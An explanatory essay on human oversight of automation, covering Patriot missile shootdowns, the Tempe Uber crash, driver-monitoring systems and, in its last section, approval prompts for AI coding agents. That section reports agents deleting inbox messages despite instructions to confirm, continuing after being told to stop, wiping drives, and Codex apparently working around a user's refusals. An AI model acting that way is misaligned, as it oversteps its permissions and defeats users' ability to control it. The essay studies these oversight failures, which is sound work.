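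The system's design contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. The director could have prevented the launch by leaving the launchers on standby, but the same order could either prepare the launchers or fire them, depending on a mode set elsewhere. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes Weapon Safe, a feature the Army added later. It has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks, because operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. With Weapon Safe on, the director could have readied his launchers without firing.

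The Tornado case is less clear-cut. Rearranging the console would not have supplied the missing codes or a better picture of the airspace. A display that marked the classification as doubtful might have given the crew a reason to wait, but only if the software could detect when a classification was unreliable.

### Why trust came easily

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that Patriot rarely met a real target. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the war, while only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot defended. With 60 Patriot units in the field, the radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small error rate could lead to one being shot down.

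This makes a crew's experience misleading. The software can classify nearly every friendly aircraft correctly and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it reports a target to shoot. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often such reports are wrong, but from weeks of trouble-free monitoring it mostly learns how well the software handles ordinary traffic.

### What the assessments examined

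After Hawley's team reported its findings, the officer responsible for Patriot's requirements asked how the Army had missed these problems in 20 years of human factors work. To find out, Hawley and his colleagues reviewed the available assessments and test reports back to the mid-1980s, when the Army set up MANPRINT, a programme to consider soldiers' abilities and training when developing equipment.

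Early assessments dealt mainly with matters such as the features of controls and displays and the choice of symbols. Specialists called these "1472 issues", after MIL-STD-1472, the US military's human engineering standard. Assessors also relied heavily on "user juries", panels of recognised experts who completed questionnaires and interviews.

Hawley accepts both methods as part of an assessment but objects that they stayed the same while the crew's job changed. Patriot began as a modest advance on the Hawk missile system, which people operated largely by hand. Over 25 years, upgrades moved more of the work to the computer and the crew gradually became supervisors, but assessments of the later upgrades were much like those of the early ones.

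Checks of controls and symbols can show that an operator will read "anti-radiation missile" correctly, but not that she will doubt the label when it is wrong. User juries have a different weakness. Operators who are unfamiliar with a new function "don't know what they don't know", and they may be satisfied with a console because they have never seen the situation in which it fails.

The most serious gap concerned an error that the Army knew about. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully correct this, and operators' training and procedures did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but no one tested whether they could.

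Catching misclassified aircraft was arguably the crew's most important remaining task, and a basic test of it would not have been hard to design. In a simulator, testers could have mixed friendly aircraft labelled as missiles with real threats and counted how often crews held their fire.

The reason nobody did this was partly organisational. Army testers treated soldiers' performance as "supportability", separate from the performance of the system. When human problems appeared in test results, officials usually dismissed them as isolated training issues to fix later, then left most of them unfixed. The MANPRINT documents never mentioned well-known accidents in similar systems, such as the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the *Vincennes* shootdown.

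Hawley admits that the specialists may have noticed more than they wrote down. He had predicted trouble in 1992, so he is not a neutral judge of whether others should have foreseen it. But the Defense Science Board also concluded that operators needed more control over what a Patriot battery did, and that this would require changing software, displays and training.

### From design to misplaced trust

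General Michael Vane, who commissioned the study, had asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He complained that they lacked vigilance and had "absolute trust in automation". Hawley traces this trust to decisions other people had made years earlier.

Hawley's explanation starts with what he calls "undisciplined automation" in the design. Developers automated functions without working out which tasks this left for the crew, whether people could reasonably do them, or how to train the crew. The effects were worse because developers looked for technical fixes to the classification errors, while users either did not know about the errors or did little about them.

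The apparent success of 1991 shaped the culture of the Patriot units, which emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training reinforced these habits through fixed drills, which crews practised much as they practised setting up the equipment. Evaluations covered only those drills, so good scores supported the belief among crews and their commanders that the crews were ready for combat.

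Staffing made things worse, because the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. After 1991 it had reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley argues that the conditions for automation bias were in place by the time the war began. An inexperienced operator who had practised only routine cases and had heard that the software was reliable had little basis for overruling it.

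Hawley's account explains the events in broad terms and does not reconstruct what each operator thought. It cannot show that changing any one factor would have saved the aircraft. But it fits the evidence better than carelessness does, since the crew that shot down the Tornado followed its training and rules of engagement.

### Bainbridge's irony

Before Patriot entered service, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. A designer who considers people unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, often with little support for doing them. One of these tasks is to take over when the automation fails.

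Taking over requires skill, and people lose skills they do not use. Bainbridge compares experienced and inexperienced operators changing the output of an industrial process. The experienced operator makes a few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to the new level. With the inexperienced operator, it swings above and below the target. After years of watching a computer make such changes, an expert may perform more like a beginner. Automation therefore deprives people of practice in a task they must take over when something has already gone wrong.

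Diagnosing a fault also takes cognitive skill, which matters more for Patriot. An operator has to identify an object from its speed, height and course, and from what else is in the sky. The software normally does this, so the operator mainly needs to do it when the software is wrong, possibly within seconds.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites Bainbridge's warning that automated systems may be "riding on the skills" of people who once did the job by hand. Later operators will not have those skills, and many of the 2003 crews had probably never developed them, since they had trained mostly on routine drills.

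The usual remedy is regular practice in a simulator. Hawley and colleagues note that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody knows about. That limit did not apply to Patriot's classification errors, which tests had revealed years before.

### How an interface check can miss the task

An inspector could have confirmed that the Patriot system's symbols were legible, its controls were within reach and its users were satisfied, even though the crew no longer knew enough to tell when the software was wrong. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the crew had lost epistemic access. This is the reverse of the problem on the *McCain*, where the required functions existed but the interface kept the crew from using them.

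The Defense Science Board lists Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures as a poor match for the conditions of the war. But usability depends on the task, and Patriot's assessors kept judging the console as equipment for operating a missile battery after its main purpose had become supervising one.

The change was easy to miss because no single decision removed the crew's ability to supervise. Each upgrade gave the software a little more to do, and an assessor who looked only at what was new on the screen would have had no reason to object. Assessors would have done better to ask at every upgrade which errors the crew now had to catch and what they needed to know to catch them.

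Checking that a person is present does not show whether they can supervise an automated weapon. Hawley writes that officials have treated the American requirement for human control of such weapons as satisfied by little more than a "warm body" at the console. He argues that a poorly trained crew turns a highly automated weapon into a fully automated one in practice. The crew can legally and physically refuse to fire, but has no good way to decide when it should.

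### Whether better training would have been enough

Training was part of the problem. The Army's board of inquiry said that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Ministry of Defence says the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but that its training had focused on generic threats rather than on the threats in Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The crew might have waited if it had known that the software could mistake a descending aircraft for a missile. A director who had practised with launchers on standby would probably have known what his order would do.

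In 2006 and early 2007, the Army tested PDB-6, a software upgrade that addressed many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. It also tried out a new coordination centre, so that two people in a van would no longer have to make firing decisions with a limited view of the airspace. Hawley's team observed the preparations and found that crews completed their training events without reaching the required level of performance. During the test, friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq, and the conditions that led to them, were "all-too-frequent".

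The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reported similar concerns in *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. It found that PDB-6 increased some operators' workload and that some tasks required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

As Hawley acknowledges, the PDB-6 test cannot separate the effects of design from those of training, because poorly prepared crews may do badly even with a good system. Yet the request to release the software mostly left out the human problems. The Army's evaluator had the authority to require a plan for fixing faulty equipment, but not for fixing inadequate training.

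The problem persisted in later tests. DOT&E's *Patriot*, covering 2013, reports that training "remains inadequate" for complex engagements, as it was in the two previous software tests. Many experienced operators had left the test unit for units about to deploy. The Army made some improvements, such as teaching crews to question the software's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

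It is hard to say how much training alone could have achieved, because the Army never fully tried it. In the Armed Forces Journal article, Hawley distinguishes ordinary training from expertise, which takes several years of full-time work to develop. Under Army personnel rules, people moved on before they could acquire it. His team demonstrated a more demanding programme, built around practice with expert instructors, and got good results. Units received some of the equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which he considered more important.

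The same article weakens the case for treating training as an alternative to design. Hawley's team was mildly surprised that changes meant to give operators more control also gave them more to learn. Training and equipment can fail together in other weapons too. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18, one of several recent friendly-fire cases listed in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a Navy investigation found that rushed training and failed equipment had both contributed.

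Better training would probably have saved the F/A-18 and might have saved the Tornado, but it could not have supplied the battery's missing communications equipment or given its crew more time. To know what to teach, instructors would also have needed the analysis of the supervisory task that the assessments had left out. By 2017 Hawley doubted that even good training could make people reliable supervisors of complex automation, and called this in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation".

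After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission. Hawley writes that the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more missiles to shoot down.

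## The 2018 Tempe crash and driver monitoring: keeping a supervisor attentive

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel with working brakes and steering and a clear view of the road, but she was looking down at her phone until about a second before the impact.

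Of the four conditions for effective oversight, Vasquez mainly lacked self-control, because she did not keep her attention on the road. She needed no special knowledge to recognise a pedestrian, whereas the Patriot crews in Iraq watched their displays but did not know enough to doubt them.

### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. Investigators reconstructed the crash from the car's logs and footage from a camera that faced the driver. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

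| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has been looking down for a moment |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
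| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and begins a one-second delay before any emergency response | Looking down |
| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
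| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered this.

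Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. When a situation called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. The driver got no signal that the wait had begun. After the second had passed, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg and hard braking could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded the alert and planned to slow down gently.

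An alert at the start of the delay would hardly have helped. At the braking rate police measured on that road, Vasquez would have had less than a tenth of a second to react and still stop in time. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning might have done better. In Volvo's simulations it sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. By the same calculation, that leaves a driver about 1.3 seconds to start braking. Volvo also simulated its automatic emergency braking with no response from the driver. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

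These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber switched off both Volvo systems whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. This left Vasquez as the main safeguard in an emergency.

### What the driver could do and what the job asked of her

Vasquez could take control at any time by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob beside her. Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Four days after the crash, police placed an officer in dark clothing with a bicycle near the same spot at night. A colleague driving the Uber car slowly towards the officer could see her from 637 feet away.

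The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash. The estimate allows for the fact that a driver coming out of a bend in the road might not have looked towards Herzberg as soon as the software detected her.

The job was also the uneventful kind that Sterz and colleagues warn about. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. She had last needed to take over about 19 minutes before the crash, when the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. That was fast enough for a routine handover, but it would have been too slow even for Volvo's 2.5-second collision warning. A driver who relies on alerts needs more time to respond than one who is already watching the road.

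Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare events vigilance. The NTSB reviews research on settings from air traffic control to simulated industrial plants, which finds that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and detect fewer of them when failures are rare. The board calls the result automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to an automated system, typically because it seldom goes wrong. As with Bainbridge's irony, making automation more reliable can make its supervisor worse at monitoring it. Attention also declines when people answer a long run of approval prompts, but a prompt at least marks the moment when a decision is due, which Vasquez had to recognize on her own.

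Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat beside them and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then simplified note-taking with a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The NTSB points out that the second person could also have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her duties. Vasquez had begun her training as a note-taker and switched to working alone less than five months before the crash.

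Uber did little to find out whether its drivers were paying attention. A camera filmed them, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

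Camera footage from her last drive could have shown a supervisor that she was often not watching the road. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. One of these glances lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road as the crash and about 23 minutes before it. A camera system that sounded an alarm after a few seconds could have prompted her to look up long before Herzberg stepped into the road.

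### The driver's conduct and Uber's

Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no such use. Records from a video service showed that her account streamed a television show throughout the trip.

The operator had placed the phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, so her distraction cannot have been only a gradual loss of vigilance during that trip. The NTSB describes her behaviour both as a typical effect of automation complacency and as deliberate. Both descriptions can be true, because she may have learned from dozens of uneventful trips that she could watch television and nothing would happen. But she still chose to watch it, although Uber's rules and Arizona law both prohibited doing so.

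The National Transportation Safety Board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and lack of adequate measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to the company's inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management.

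The board also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, as contributing factors. The state did not require companies to apply for permission to test automated cars or to explain how they would keep drivers attentive.

In the *McCain* case, the same board put the Navy's oversight first and the crew's mistakes second. The different order for Tempe is reasonable because the sailors were trying to regain control and their console hindered them, while nothing on the Volvo's dashboard stopped Vasquez from braking. Tempe is therefore only partly a design-mediated failure. Uber's workflow made inattention likely and hard to detect, but she could still watch the road. Uber had good reason to expect what she did, since it had already caught 18 drivers using their phones.

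Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). ABC15 reported that the plea agreement would turn the offence into a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. The original charge carried a minimum of one year in prison.

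Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later with two people in each car. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, down from ten. A new camera system chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and changed its software to keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Because Uber made so many changes at once, it is hard to say how much the camera contributed to safety.

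### How cars check whether the driver is paying attention

Vasquez was a trained employee on a fixed route. Ordinary customers have much the same job when they drive cars with partial automation, which engineers call Level 2. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver has to watch the road constantly and take over when the automation fails. Carmakers check the driver's attention mainly with sensors in the steering wheel and cameras that track the eyes.

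A torque sensor measures the turning force that the driver applies to the wheel, and the car gives a warning if the sensor registers none for a set time. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a Ford system in which the first warning appears after 15 seconds without steering input. Such a sensor can detect that a driver has let go of the wheel, but not where she is looking. It can therefore pass a driver who is reading messages with one hand on the wheel and fail one who is watching the road with her hands in her lap. Drivers can also cheat by attaching a weight to the wheel.

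Even a genuine reading from a steering-wheel sensor gives little information about a driver's attention. On a trip that ended in a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, a driver used Tesla's Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the car detected his hands applying force to the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. This shows that he rarely steered, but not how much of the time he was watching the road.

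A camera gives more direct evidence of attention. In Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, a camera on the steering column tracks where the driver's eyes and head are pointed. The software assigns each glance to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central touch screen or the footwell, and counts only glances at the windscreen as attentive. A driver who looks elsewhere for five seconds gets a warning. If she still does not look up, the warnings become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes.

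Two crashes in early 2024 exposed gaps in this method. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed the stationary car's driver. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked at the touch screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Ford's software restarted its five-second count whenever it detected a forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds, so it classified him as attentive. He had looked at the road for a total of one second, never long enough to recognise the stopped car as a hazard.

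About a week later, in Philadelphia, another Ford using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing their drivers. The camera data recorded the Ford's driver as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. But a photograph from the same camera showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators then asked a man in a similar car to look at a phone in that position, and the software recorded his gaze as on the windscreen every time.

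The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol, and Ford's camera system was not designed to detect such impairment. A camera that tracks only gaze cannot detect whether someone who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

Better rules for interpreting glances would close some of these gaps. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates the safety of new cars, expects the best-rated ones to warn drivers who look away for three seconds. They must also warn drivers whose shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets that count. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a car that met this standard would probably have warned him about his repeated glances. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. In March 2026, the NTSB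 called for similar standards in the United States, which had none.

### The Autopilot recall

The most prominent American dispute over driver monitoring concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated roughly 1,000 crashes in which drivers had been using it. According to ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*, the two-year investigation found that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security and was easy to misuse. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes an inquiry that combined crash analysis, human factors research and vehicle tests.

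NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes how the investigation led to a recall. The agency began presenting its concerns to Tesla in October 2023, and on 12 December Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars. In the filing, Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings but agreed to add warnings and alerts. Owners received these through an over-the-air software update.

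In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update had worked. One reason was that cars had crashed at least 20 times after receiving the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). These crashes do not prove that the update failed, because even an effective update would not prevent every crash, and judging its effect would require knowing how far the updated cars had driven with Autopilot on.

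NHTSA's own tests are stronger evidence on one point, that the update gave no earlier warning to drivers who blocked the cabin camera. With the camera covered, the agency found no difference in when warnings began between cars with and without the update.

NHTSA also objected that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. This is an odd way to prevent misuse, since the drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot have the least reason to choose stricter supervision. Auto Dealer Today also reported concern that Tesla had made other changes that seemed related to the same problems but left them out of the recall.

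By January 2026 Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure whether drivers pay more attention after the update.

In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary about 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when something blocked the camera or when drivers wore hats or sunglasses to defeat it. NHTSA had tested some of these conditions in 2024. The article gives no outcome for the 2024 review, but describes two newer NHTSA investigations into Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system, which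 also requires constant supervision. One concerns poor visibility and covers 3.2 million cars, and the other concerns traffic violations and covers 2.9 million.

In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more fatal US crashes in which federal records listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged. A system can be engaged without causing a crash, and the agency redacts parts of these records, which makes it harder to tell what each driver was doing.

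### Does monitoring help drivers take over?

A driver-monitoring system can get drivers to look up or touch the wheel without making them better at taking control. To test whether monitoring improves takeovers, researchers could expose comparable drivers to the same sudden hazard, with and without monitoring, and count how many brake in time. Much of the evidence the NTSB gathered from everyday driving measures attention rather than takeover performance.

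In one such study, Mueller and colleagues (2025) recorded drivers using partial automation that required their hands on the wheel. The drivers received an initial hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph. The warnings may have made drivers touch the wheel, but the drivers evidently did not learn to keep their hands on it.

The two Ford crashes also show that a driver can respond to a warning without resuming supervision. The San Antonio driver received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and the Philadelphia driver received one 26 seconds before. Both had looked back towards the windscreen by the time of impact, but neither braked or steered. These are only two cases, and investigators chose them because they ended in crashes, so they cannot be used to estimate how many crashes the same warnings prevented.

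Looking at a hazard may not be enough either. The NTSB cites work by Victor and colleagues (2018) showing that drivers can see a hazard ahead and still expect the car to deal with it. A gaze camera would rate such a driver as fully attentive, but she lacks epistemic access because she does not know that she needs to act.

Drivers' beliefs about their cars therefore matter as well. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers. The share who felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. Owners who felt more comfortable with this also reported doing more non-driving activities behind the wheel. The survey cannot show how much of the difference the cars themselves caused, since people with different attitudes may buy different brands.

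The NTSB argues that designers should keep drivers involved in driving as well as monitoring them. One way is to let the driver and the automation steer together. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that shared steering makes a car hold the centre of its lane less precisely but improves the driver's engagement. The driver can feel that the steering is imperfect, which discourages her from relying on it too much. This works only if her hands are on the wheel, but systems such as BlueCruise are marketed as hands-free.

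## Approval prompts in AI coding tools: the power to refuse, seldom used well

Many AI coding tools pause for approval before acting, so their users, unlike Vasquez, do not have to notice for themselves that they need to make a decision.

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program, called a harness, that can read and change files and run commands on the user's computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work together. The user types in a task, the model proposes a step, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next step, and this sometimes repeats hundreds of times in a session. Before some steps, the harness shows an approval prompt, which displays the proposed action and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before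 running commands or changing files, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic began to change that default in August 2026.

In principle, approval prompts meet the conditions for control very well. The user has causal power because the harness does not run a command she refuses. An instruction in ordinary language gives her less causal power. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. An approval prompt also displays the command, which gives the user some epistemic access, and few users want to damage their own files. The user also has time to think because the agent waits for her answer, whereas a robot arm keeps moving while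 its supervisor thinks.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people use the power to refuse. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

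Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, a second model that judges each action before it runs. The check blocked 937 (89%) and did no worse in long sessions.

The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and both missed 110. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, if they had behaved the same way.

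Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people answer so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The fall from 17% to 5% fits that description. But about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the misses. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, and others may not have understood the command or cared what it did.

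The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care than most users and may have checked commands less carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so it is hard to say in which direction the setting biased the result. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. Testers who reached fifty prompts may therefore have differed from the others in ways other than tiredness.

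Anthropic was also making the case for its own product change, since the article announces that the automated check will replace most prompts, and this is a reason to want an independent replication. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to attribute to presentation, and a great strength of the experiment is that the experimenters knew which command was dangerous.

In ordinary use, according to the same article, users refuse 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch danger. It does suggest that they read plans and are willing to say no. Plans come up less often than commands, and users already have a view on how to do the job they asked for.

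However, approving a plan leaves the individual commands unchecked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate description of what it would do. But an agent can depart from a sensible plan or carry it out with a destructive command.

### Why the approval rate cannot show control

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier article, and takes the high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. This may well be true, but it does not follow from the rate.

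Suppose a user answers 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous commands, and refuses 30. Her approval rate is 97% whether those 30 refusals include all the dangerous commands or none of them.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every danger, with some false alarms | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | About 0.3 of 10 | About 29.7 of 990 | 97% |
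| Refuses only harmless commands | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% |
| Makes no mistakes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99% |

The first three reviewers have the same approval rate, although one stops every dangerous command and another stops none. The flawless reviewer has a higher approval rate than all three. Approval rates can therefore rise because users have stopped reading or because the agent proposes fewer bad commands, and either could explain the rise from 93% to 97%.

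The useful figure is the share of dangerous commands that the user refuses. Calculating it requires knowing which commands were dangerous, which a log of clicks does not show. Anthropic's experiment provided that information by planting a known fault. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, the user in the example would refuse one or two of the ten dangerous commands, whatever her approval rate.

### What a prompt leaves out

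Even a user who reads every prompt may not learn what she needs to know. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. In 158 cases the agent had done confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover from the damage, 40% involved a permanent loss.

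Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with a few reports in both groups. The harness contributed to 218 reports and the model to 168, so many of the problems did not come from user review alone. We cannot tell from public reports how often prompts work, since few people write to a forum about a command they sensibly refused, but the reports are better evidence of how review fails.

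An approval prompt shows a command but not its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user who approves it authorises whatever code the file contains. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that a standard command to clear and rebuild a program can delete only temporary files in one project and the source code as well in another, and that no reviewer, human or automated, can tell which from the command alone. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in working products consist of a raw command on a single line, which it ranks as the shallowest kind of information.

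This is another case of the gulf of evaluation, since the programmer may have to open several files to find out what she is approving. Displays that show an action's effects instead of its text could narrow the gulf.

Refusing a command also doesn't always prevent its outcome, since an agent that may not delete a file with one command can often delete it with another. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while, Codex stopped asking but carried on with the task, and the interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals. Because users often do want the agent to find another route, Salerno and colleagues suggest separate ways to reject a single action and to rule out a whole approach.

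An approval can cover more than the user intends. Zhong and colleagues show a Codex prompt for replacing one word in one file. The prompt includes an option to stop asking about that editing command in future, so a user who wants to save a click may give up the chance to refuse many later edits.

### Careful people, careless approvals

Programmers' accounts of their own reviewing are more favourable than the experiment's results. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Reading every request takes time, and one interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

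Skimming could be sensible if people slowed down for the requests that matter. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Yet most of Anthropic's testers did not slow down for a clearly dangerous command. The two results do not strictly conflict, since the people and settings differed, but people who approve without looking also cannot reliably report what they missed.

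Developers who review an agent's code carefully still often approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review can miss harmful actions because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

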